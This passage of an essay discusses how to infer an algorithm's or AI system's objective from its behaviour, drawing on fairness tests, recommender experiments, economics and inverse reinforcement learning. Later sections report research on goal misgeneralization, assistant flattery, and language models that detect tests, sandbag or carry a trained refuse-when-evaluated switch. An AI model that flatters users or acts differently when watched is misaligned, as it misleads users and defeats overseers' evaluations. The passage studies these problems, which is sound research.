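Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, applied an outcome test to older versions of two algorithms at LinkedIn, a professional networking site where both worked. One, InstaJobs, notified members about a new job if their score was above a cutoff. The score predicted whether they would apply and whether a recruiter would pay attention to the application. Since LinkedIn had the scores, Yu and Saint-Jacques could look directly at members just above the cutoff. Men in this range had better outcomes than women with similar scores, so the algorithm was underrating men. They estimated that correcting this would improve the total outcome by almost 1% without sending more notifications.

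Under the other algorithm, which suggested new contacts, women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, which implies that it underrated women. However, the paper also reports that a correction would move men up the list, which is inconsistent with underrating women.

The test can only show whether an algorithm is biased relative to the outcome it predicts. If recruiters ignore qualified women, an algorithm that accurately predicts this will pass, even though it may be spreading the recruiters' prejudice. An algorithm that rates equally qualified men and women the same will appear to underrate men. Yu and Saint-Jacques deliberately separate the algorithm's bias from its users' bias because the remedies differ. Correcting the scores won't make recruiters less prejudiced, but drawing attention to applicants' experience might.

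An outside auditor may see a ranked list but not the scores behind it. In *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021) point out that if an algorithm ranks people by their expected outcomes, people in each position should do at least as well on average as those one place below, regardless of group. They tested this on InstaJobs by ranking up to 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average in all ten pairs of positions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The scores, which the test hadn't used, confirmed that the algorithm underrated men.

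This test could miss a small bias, because the higher-ranked person may be so much better that a small penalty doesn't change the order. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever a list passes, some possible set of hidden information would make the ranking unbiased, so no other test could prove bias from the same data. They also note that an algorithm can behave as if it had animus when its training data understate one group's outcomes.

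An auditor who can rerun the decision rule and see its scores can find marginal cases without assuming beta curves or an equilibrium. The auditor can also change an applicant's group while keeping everything else the same, or check whether the cutoff varies with employment, which was the difficulty in Canay and colleagues' argument. Changing only the recorded group isn't enough if the rule also uses stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. If the system first predicts repayment and then applies a separate cutoff, the auditor can distinguish a mistaken prediction from a stricter standard, which nobody could do from the two judges' decisions.

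Rerunning the rule doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To learn that, the lender would have to approve some of them, ideally at random. Old applications also can't show how people would respond to a different rule, because the applicants prepared for the existing one. To estimate Lee and colleagues' correction, the lender could vary the cutoff and see how new applicants adapt.

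## Can a feed's effects show what its recommender was built to maximise?

People adapt to recommender systems (the AI systems that choose and rank posts in a feed), as they do to lenders. Users click on some of what they see, creators make more of whatever gets attention, and the recommender learns from the clicks. If a feed fills with angry posts, any of the three could be the cause.

Suppose angry posts get three clicks for every click on a calm one. This ratio is the product of three others: how many angry posts creators write for each calm one, how many times as often the ranking shows an angry post as a calm one, and how many times as often users click on an angry post as a calm one when they see it.

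| Main cause | Supply | Ranking | Clicking | Ratio of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators write more angry posts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The ranking favours angry posts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Users click on angry posts more | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An analyst can't distinguish these cases from clicks alone. A record of what users saw would identify the third, because it is the only one in which they see as many calm posts as angry ones. To separate the first two, the analyst also needs to know which posts the recommender could have shown but didn't. Even these data describe only a single moment. If the ranking favours angry posts today, creators may write more of them tomorrow, and an analyst who measures the feed then will attribute part of the ranking's effect to the creators.

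Counting clicks on recommendations can also exaggerate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes earlier estimates, based on such counts, that recommenders generate roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. But someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

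### Clicking on things you don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The content's "moreishness", p, is the probability that the impulsive self carries on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and consuming any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

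On average, the thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then consumes another p/(1 − p). This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

where the benefit is what the thoughtful self gets out of the session. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1, and compare two feeds:

| | Items the user wants | Further items | Session length | Benefit |
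|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad feed (q = 3/4, p = 1/2) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Chips feed (q = 1/2, p = 3/4) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, not just the same average. Swapping p and q swaps the two parts of the session but leaves the probability of every total length unchanged, so the feeds are observationally equivalent for a platform that sees only session lengths.

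The platform in this model aims to do what is best for its users. It assumes that people stay longer when they are happier, so it picks the content that keeps them longest, as a platform that cared only about engagement would. A ranking that maximises engagement could therefore come from a good objective and a mistaken belief about users.

If the platform raises the chips feed's moreishness to 0.8, the average session lengthens to six items and the benefit falls to zero. Above 0.8, the thoughtful self stops visiting. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

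Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform can do for users if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough.

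To find out which kind of content it has, a platform needs other data. It could survey people after each session. In the example, people who have just consumed ten items would report an average benefit of about 14.5 on the salad feed and −1.5 on the chips feed. It could also ask how much they had meant to consume, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. The platform could also insert a suggested break. If many people leave immediately, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from design changes like this depend on the designer's intuition about how the change affects people. Interpreting the surveys also requires assuming that the thoughtful self is answering.

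### Comparing Twitter's ranking with two alternatives

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate the effects of Twitter's ranking from those of its users' choices. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from. Since people choose whom to follow, the second list gives some idea of what they would see without the ranking.

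The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore seems to have fitted users' behaviour better than their stated preferences, at least for politics.

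Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But the reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A system built to satisfy users could therefore also produce a one-sided feed. This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would like.

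The ranking also influences the list of latest tweets. Users may have found some of the accounts through it, and the people writing the tweets may have learned which tweets it promotes. Milli and colleagues point out both problems, and a later experiment on the same platform shows that the first matters.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US X users in 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant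 effect on their political views.

The likely reason is that people keep the accounts the algorithm leads them to. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from conservative accounts would be 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. An analyst who only turned the algorithm off could therefore wrongly conclude that it had never had any effect. However, the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

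Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts rose by only about one percentage point. This difference need not come from the political preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing content. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, and an algorithm built only to maximise engagement could favour conservative posts if they happened to attract more of it. The experiment measures the algorithm's effect on people's views, but its results are consistent with an algorithm built to maximise engagement or one built to promote conservative content.

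### Accounts that follow YouTube's suggestions

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommender from viewers' own choices (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos so that YouTube would learn the same preferences about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.

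On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from beside the video after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

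Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the real people had also been using YouTube's recommendations. It shows that someone who clicked only on recommendations would see more moderate videos than these people did with their mix of recommendations, searches and subscriptions. We can't tell from this what the real people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, or whether years of recommendations had shaped their tastes.

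Moderate recommendations also don't show why YouTube makes them. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this had reduced the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. That change could explain the moderate recommendations. But a system that maximised viewing time would make similar recommendations if moderate videos kept people watching for longer.

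### Echo chambers without an engagement objective

An engagement objective can make a feed more divisive. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. But a divided network doesn't prove that its recommender was built to maximise engagement.

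In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow each other. About 92% of follows were between users with the same political affiliation, and a tenth of the users had at least three quarters of all followers.

The paper describes this network as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from people they didn't follow. A version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. The partisan clusters remained, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. (The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them.) Popularity ranking therefore caused much of the inequality in this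 simulation, but some inequality and all of the clustering arose without it.

It isn't clear how well this result applies to real people. The language models may have exaggerated partisan behaviour because they learned stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and Larooij and Törnberg warn about bias and the difficulty of checking such simulations against real data. The result still shows that echo chambers are weak evidence of an engagement objective. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) suggests using simulations to compare possible changes before testing them on humans, which suits them better than estimating the size of an effect on real people.

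### Reranking real feeds

Browser extensions let researchers rerank a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X for 1,256 people in a ten-day experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. When they moved these posts down the feed, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and when they added more, people felt 2.5 degrees colder.

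*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest such experiment, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings only reordered posts, for example by promoting compassionate or well-reasoned ones, while others added news or replaced political posts. Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing party by about 1.5 degrees. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

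The effects on time spent are more informative about the platforms' objectives:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

If a ranking already maximises the time people spend, no other ranking of the same posts can increase it. The Facebook result fits a ranking that maximises time, but a ranking that maximises likes or comments might give the same result. The X result is evidence that X's ranking was not maximising active time for these users. Both rankings that only reordered posts appeared to increase time on X, so new content can't fully explain the increase.

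X might still have been trying to maximise time spent on the platform and doing it badly. It might also have been maximising something else, such as replies, advertising revenue, or time across all devices, since the extension worked only on desktop computers. So an analyst can use an experiment to reject a particular objective only by assuming that the system pursues it well. Stray and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that we can't assume every platform has already reached the point where it can't provide more social benefit without losing business.

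These experiments also leave creators' incentives almost unchanged, because they cover so few users. If X used one of these rankings for everyone, politicians and journalists might write more constructive posts. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, but their experiment couldn't test it.

### The rule and the objective behind it

An experiment can measure what happens when a platform changes its ranking rule, the method it uses to score posts. The objective is the purpose of that rule. Suppose three platforms rank posts by how many replies they expect each post to get. One does so because replies bring in advertising revenue, another because it thinks people enjoy conversations, and the third because its owner wants more political arguments. All three would have the same feed, and an experiment that replaced the rule with a chronological feed would have the same effect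 on each.

The difference between the platforms would matter if a regulator banned ranking by replies. The first platform would look for another rule that brought in as much revenue, while the second might accept a rule based on surveys.

Published ranking code can show which signals a rule uses, but it may not explain why the company chose them. If the rule includes a trained model, it may also have an objective of its own. A model trained to predict replies has accuracy as its objective, even if the company uses its predictions to make money.

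### Why does an assistant flatter?

Conversational assistants raise the same problem when they flatter their users. Suppose an assistant tells someone that a weak business plan is brilliant. The conversation could look the same under any of three explanations. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to praise. The company may have tested several versions and kept the one that brought people back most often. Or the assistant may have learned to flatter from training text in which polite people encourage each other.

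The developer could compare the model before and after training it on ratings. If the model flatters people only after that training, the training probably caused it. This wouldn't rule out a commercial motive, since the company might have chosen to train on ratings because highly rated assistants sell more subscriptions. If the model flattered people just as much before, the ratings didn't start the problem, although the company may have left the flattery in because it was profitable.

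Finding out what the finished assistant aims at requires a different test. The developer could show it the same weak plan from two people, one who welcomed criticism earlier in the conversation and one who reacted angrily to it. An assistant that aims for approval should criticise the plan to the first person and praise it to the second. One that praises everything out of habit should praise it to both, and one that aims to help should tell both people about the plan's faults, perhaps more gently in the second case.

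The problem with the salad and chips feeds also arises with companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or romance. A lonely person may stay in a long conversation because they want to, or because the chatbot's constant flattery makes it hard to leave. A survey at the end of the conversation is less useful here than for a feed, because flattery can change the answer. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant may sincerely report that the conversation was valuable. It would be better to ask them again after a bank has assessed the plan.

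## When do objectives that agree in equilibrium come apart?

A change in circumstances distinguishes two candidate objectives only if it shifts the best choices under them by different amounts. If it shifts both equally, the analyst can't tell the objectives apart, however large the change is. For example, growth in demand affected the cartel and the competitive firms in the same way, while a rotation of the demand curve changed only the cartel's price.

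The four platforms that all show 60% sensational posts follow the same rule. Suppose that tastes change and the share users prefer on reflection, b, falls by 0.2. Or suppose that tastes stay the same but all the platform's rivals close. If each system notices the change and adapts to it, the platforms respond like this:

| Platform | Before | Users' ideal share falls by 0.2 | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|---|
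| Engagement platform | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixed platform | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Satisfaction platform | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Constrained platform | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The first three platforms follow the formula s = wa + (1 − w)b, so when b changes, the share changes by 1 − w times as much. If b falls by 0.2 and the share falls by 0.1, an analyst can infer that w is 0.5 without knowing where either peak is. But the constrained platform moves to 0.4, just as the satisfaction platform does, because its users will now accept nothing else. Only the fall in competition distinguishes these two. Since that fall doesn't affect the first three platforms, the analyst needs to see the change in b as well to tell all four apart.

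### Behaviour that nobody sees

While its rivals are open, the constrained platform never shows 90% sensational posts, so its feed contains no record of how users would react to that. Economists call such situations "off the equilibrium path" because they never arise while everyone keeps to equilibrium behaviour. The platform stays at 0.6 because it expects users to leave if it moves. That expectation could be wrong, and the platform would never find out because it never moves.

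*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named this kind of outcome. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. The beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if players acted differently, because no player sees anything that contradicts them.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example based on Alesina and Angeletos's model of taxation. A government chooses high or low redistribution, then a citizen decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution, the citizen gets 1 on average from luck and can gain another 2 by investing at a cost of 1. Under high redistribution, the citizen gets 1 whether or not they pay to invest, so they don't invest. The government's payoff is the citizen's average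 payoff, plus a fairness bonus of 0.5 if redistribution is high.

Low redistribution is better for this government, because it leads to investment and a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 under high redistribution. But if the government believes that nobody would invest under that policy either, it expects a payoff of only 1 from low redistribution. It therefore keeps redistribution high, and nobody invests, as it expected.

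A government with accurate beliefs would make the same choice if it valued fairness at more than 1. With a fairness bonus of 1.2, for example, it would get 2.2 from high redistribution and 2 from low redistribution. Decades of high redistribution and no investment could therefore come from a strong preference for fairness, or from a weak preference combined with a false belief.

Fudenberg and Levine point out that some false beliefs correct themselves. A government that tries a bad policy because of a false belief can learn from the results, but it gets no such results if the belief stops it from trying a good policy. They think firms are unlikely to stay wrong for long about small price changes, because firms make them all the time. But ignorance seems to be costly in laboratory bargaining games, where one person proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer.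 Proposers lose three to five times as much by not knowing which lower offers responders would accept as responders lose by knowingly rejecting offers. Someone who saw only the proposals might think the proposers were being generous, when they didn't know that responders would accept less.

Players can sometimes use what they know about each other's payoffs to work out what would happen off the equilibrium path, and Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which they do. For example, a government that knew investing costs 1 and brings in 2 would realise that citizens would invest under low redistribution. An analyst trying to discover an AI system's payoffs can't predict its behaviour this way, because the prediction requires already knowing those payoffs.

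### Two theories, one policy

In 1976, Sargent published a result about two kinds of theory of how money affects the economy. In one, a central bank can steady output by changing the money supply in a predictable way. In the other, only unexpected changes in money affect output. A small example shows why data from a single policy can't separate them. Let y be the percentage by which output exceeds its target, and m the percentage by which money exceeds its normal level. Suppose the bank follows the rule

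mₜ = −0.3yₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

so it expands the money supply after a slump, apart from a random error e. The first theory is

yₜ = mₜ + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where u is a random shock to output. The second is

yₜ = (mₜ − expected mₜ) + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Under the bank's rule, people expect mₜ to be −0.3yₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the second equation gives the first, with the same shocks, so both theories fit every observation equally well.

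Now suppose the bank considers responding more strongly, with a coefficient of −0.8 instead of −0.3, after output has fallen 4% below target. The first theory predicts that output will return to its target next period, on average. The second predicts that people will expect the extra money, so output will still be 2% below target, as under the old rule. As Sargent explains in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, a policy adviser needs to know which equation stays the same when the policy changes, and data from one policy regime can't provide that information. If the bank did change its rule, an analyst could check which equation still fit the data with its old coefficients.

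The bank's random errors make money vary a great deal even under one rule, but this variation isn't enough to predict what would happen under a different rule. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a ruler who takes one of a peasant's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. War breaks out half of the time, after planting. The peasant plants because this leaves 1.5 units on average, more than the 1 unit from eating the seed. An econometrician notices that high taxes raise four times as much revenue as low taxes and recommends them every year. The peasant would then eat the seed, and the ruler would get nothing. The econometrician's data include both high and low taxes, but all under a single policy. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

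### When events change several things at once

A regulator who wants to see a platform under different conditions usually has to wait for events, which often change several things together. Before an election, sensational posts might attract more clicks while users grow tired of them. If a rises by 0.2 and b falls by 0.2, the mixed platform stays at 0.6, because 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An analyst who noticed only the fall in b would wrongly conclude that this was the engagement platform. If the analyst can measure both changes, the formula

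Δs = wΔa + (1 − w)Δb

gives the right weight, unless a and b change by the same amount. In that case, the first three platforms all move together.

The effects of a change in competition are harder to separate from those of a change in objective when both may happen at once. If a platform buys its rivals, competition falls, but the new managers may also retrain its AI system. If the share of sensational posts then rises from 60% to 90%, the cause could be the old objective, which competition no longer restrains, or a new one.

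An event that affects one participant can also be a poor guide to what would happen if it affected everyone. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries decide whether to offer monopolies, such as patents, to a foreign investor. Each unit of investment creates a total benefit of 3 with a monopoly and 4 without one. If both countries refused to offer monopolies, the investor would still invest in both, and each country would get 4. But occasionally only one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. An economist comparing countries would then find no investment in those without monopolies and an average benefit of a little over 3 in those with them, and could wrongly conclude that monopolies are essential. Similarly, if one platform makes its feed calmer and loses its users, this doesn't show what would happen if every platform did the same.

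In this example, the two countries never refuse at the same time. If each refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse together only 1% of the time, so useful evidence would accumulate slowly. Real policies can also take years to have an effect, and many other things change in the meantime. A shock to the relevant variable may also be too small to be informative, as with Southwest's nearly constant presence on American Airlines' routes.

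### Choosing the environment

An experimenter who can choose the changes avoids many of these problems. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity they can't. No experiment can reveal the scale of an agent's rewards or a constant added to all of them, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. Experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another.

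In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If the agent has a discount factor of 0.8 and stays at whichever square it reaches, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

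Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment needs surprisingly few experiments. The method assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always behaves optimally:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. Each experiment can test many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If it stays, make the gamble more attractive next time, and if it gambles, make it less attractive. Each round halves the range of possible rewards.

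With 64 states, the first step takes 12 experiments, six to find the best state and six to find the worst. Seven more experiments locate all the remaining rewards to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add and remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.97 if the experimenter picked mazes at random, and 0.27 if the experimenter always picked the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions.

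Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments differently. For each one, they find the policy that would do best given their current beliefs about the reward, and calculate how far it would fall short, on average, of what someone who knew the true reward could achieve. They then observe the agent in the environment with the largest shortfall:

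max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)],

where T is the environment, π is the policy, R is the uncertain reward function and V* is the best achievable value.

Suppose an analyst thinks the satisfaction and constrained platforms' objectives are equally likely. With rivals present, a share of 0.6 is best under both objectives, so the shortfall is zero. If users' ideal share falls to 0.4, the shortfall is still zero because 0.4 is now best under both. If the rivals close, the best shares under the two objectives are 0.6 and 0.9. The best compromise is 0.75, which falls short by 0.15² = 0.0225 under either objective. The method therefore selects the environment without rivals, the only one of the three in which the platforms would choose different shares.

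This method avoids experiments on rewards that make no difference to the best policy in any available environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest shortfall is zero, the analyst's average estimate of the reward leads to an optimal policy in every available environment, even if that estimate differs from the true reward.

A developer could remove a platform's rivals in a simulation to see what happens, which a regulator can't do in a real market. Both papers assume that the agent understands each new environment and chooses well in it. A trained AI system might instead keep doing whatever worked during training.

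### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this dates from 2021 and used game-playing agents much simpler than today's AI systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiments in full, and *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gives a shorter account. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In those levels, an agent whose objective is to reach the coin behaves identically to one whose objective is to go right.

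When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward was correct, so a developer who checked only the training objective would have found nothing wrong.

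An agent's success rate can hide this problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. But a simple program that ignored the coin and kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin slightly less often than the researchers estimated an agent that ignored it would, so the coin may have had some influence.

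The goals "go right" and "go to the wall" also produce the same behavior in the training levels. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the actions had therefore learned different goals from the same levels.

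Agents learned to pursue the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. But in a maze game where agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner, they kept relying on its location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

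Training may also leave the intended goal undefined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape should matter. Similarly, if a rival's price always follows costs during training, a pricing system might learn to follow either costs or the rival's price. The difference would appear only when the rival changed its price for a reason other than costs.

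### What if the system recognises the test?

Developers can put a language model in unusual situations to distinguish between its possible objectives. But the model may detect the test and behave differently. Santos-Grueiro cites evidence that language models adapt to test settings, including by sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than they can). A model with a bad objective could then give the same answers as a model with a good one in every test, which Santos-Grueiro calls normative indistinguishability.

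Santos-Grueiro proves that behaviour in tests can't reveal which kind of model is being tested, given three assumptions: the tests cover only some of the situations a model could meet, the model can respond to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and at least two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so whether real models meet that assumption matters more than the proof. The cues make extra testing less useful, because a model that behaves well whenever it sees signs of a test won't be exposed by more tests with the same signs.

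In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two agents that had to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, guardrails always surrounded the bridge. One agent was careful everywhere, and the other took risky shortcuts when it saw too few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. In a second environment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

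Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" if its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" if they announced ordinary use. It answered every new prompt correctly when the instructions used the wording from training, but was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases when they were reworded. In two thirds of the reworded cases, its answer contained neither word, and all but one of the rest were "refuse". The model had learned to recognise particular phrases rather than the general idea of a test.

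This experiment shows that a model can have a hidden switch. Santos-Grueiro argues that we can't rely on training to favour simpler behaviour, because about 1,500 examples were enough to create the switch. But those examples directly taught the model to switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would do the same.

One way to limit the problem is to make tests resemble ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound based on I, the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is in a test. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, the probability of any kind of behaviour can differ between them by at most

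√(2I).

If I is 0.02, measured in natural units, the difference can be at most 20 percentage points. To reduce that to 2 points, the tests would have to leak only a hundredth as much information. If the model can always tell when it is being tested, I is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. This makes it harder to design environments that separate objectives. A market in which all rivals have suddenly vanished may be very informative, but is easy to recognise as artificial.

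The result also wouldn't apply to a system too simple to respond to context, but modern language models do respond to context. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends looking inside the model as well as at its answers. Two models that give the same answers may reach them through different calculations, and researchers may be able to detect the difference. They would still have to work out which calculation reflects a good objective, and they could easily get this wrong. For example, anyone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

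## What can be bounded when the objective cannot be pinned down?

Even if no available test can single out an AI system's objective, the data may rule out many candidates. In partial identification, the analyst states some assumptions and reports every candidate that fits both the assumptions and the data. More data of the same kind help to locate the edges of this set, but shrinking it takes stronger assumptions or a new kind of data.

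Take the feed with 60% sensational posts. If the platform follows the formula given earlier, its weight on engagement is

w = (0.6 − b) / (a − b).

Suppose click data put the engagement peak a between 0.7 and 0.9, and surveys put users' preferred share b between 0.3 and 0.5. Within these ranges, w falls as a or b rises, so it ranges from 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 when both are at their highest to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 when both are at their lowest. Every weight in between fits equally well. The table shows how the set of possible weights shrinks as the analyst assumes more.

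| What the analyst assumes about the peaks | Possible weights on engagement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| a is between 0.7 and 0.9 | 0 to 0.86 |
| Also, b is between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| a is between 0.75 and 0.85, and b between 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| a is 0.8 and b is 0.4 | 0.5 |

Charles Manski, the economist who did most to develop the method, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A reader who doubts that surveys can locate b to within 0.1 can stop at the third row.

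Now suppose users' tastes change. New surveys show that b has fallen by between 0.15 and 0.25, and the share of sensational posts falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If a hasn't changed, 1 − w is the 0.1 fall in the share divided by the fall in b, so w is between 0.33 and 0.60. This range replaces the old one because it lies inside it.

If the share had fallen to 0.4 instead, w could be at most 0.2, and no weight would fit both the original feed and the response. An empty set of weights means that at least one assumption is wrong. The constrained platform would produce this result, because what its users will accept determines its feed.

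### Bidders who jump and bidders who learn

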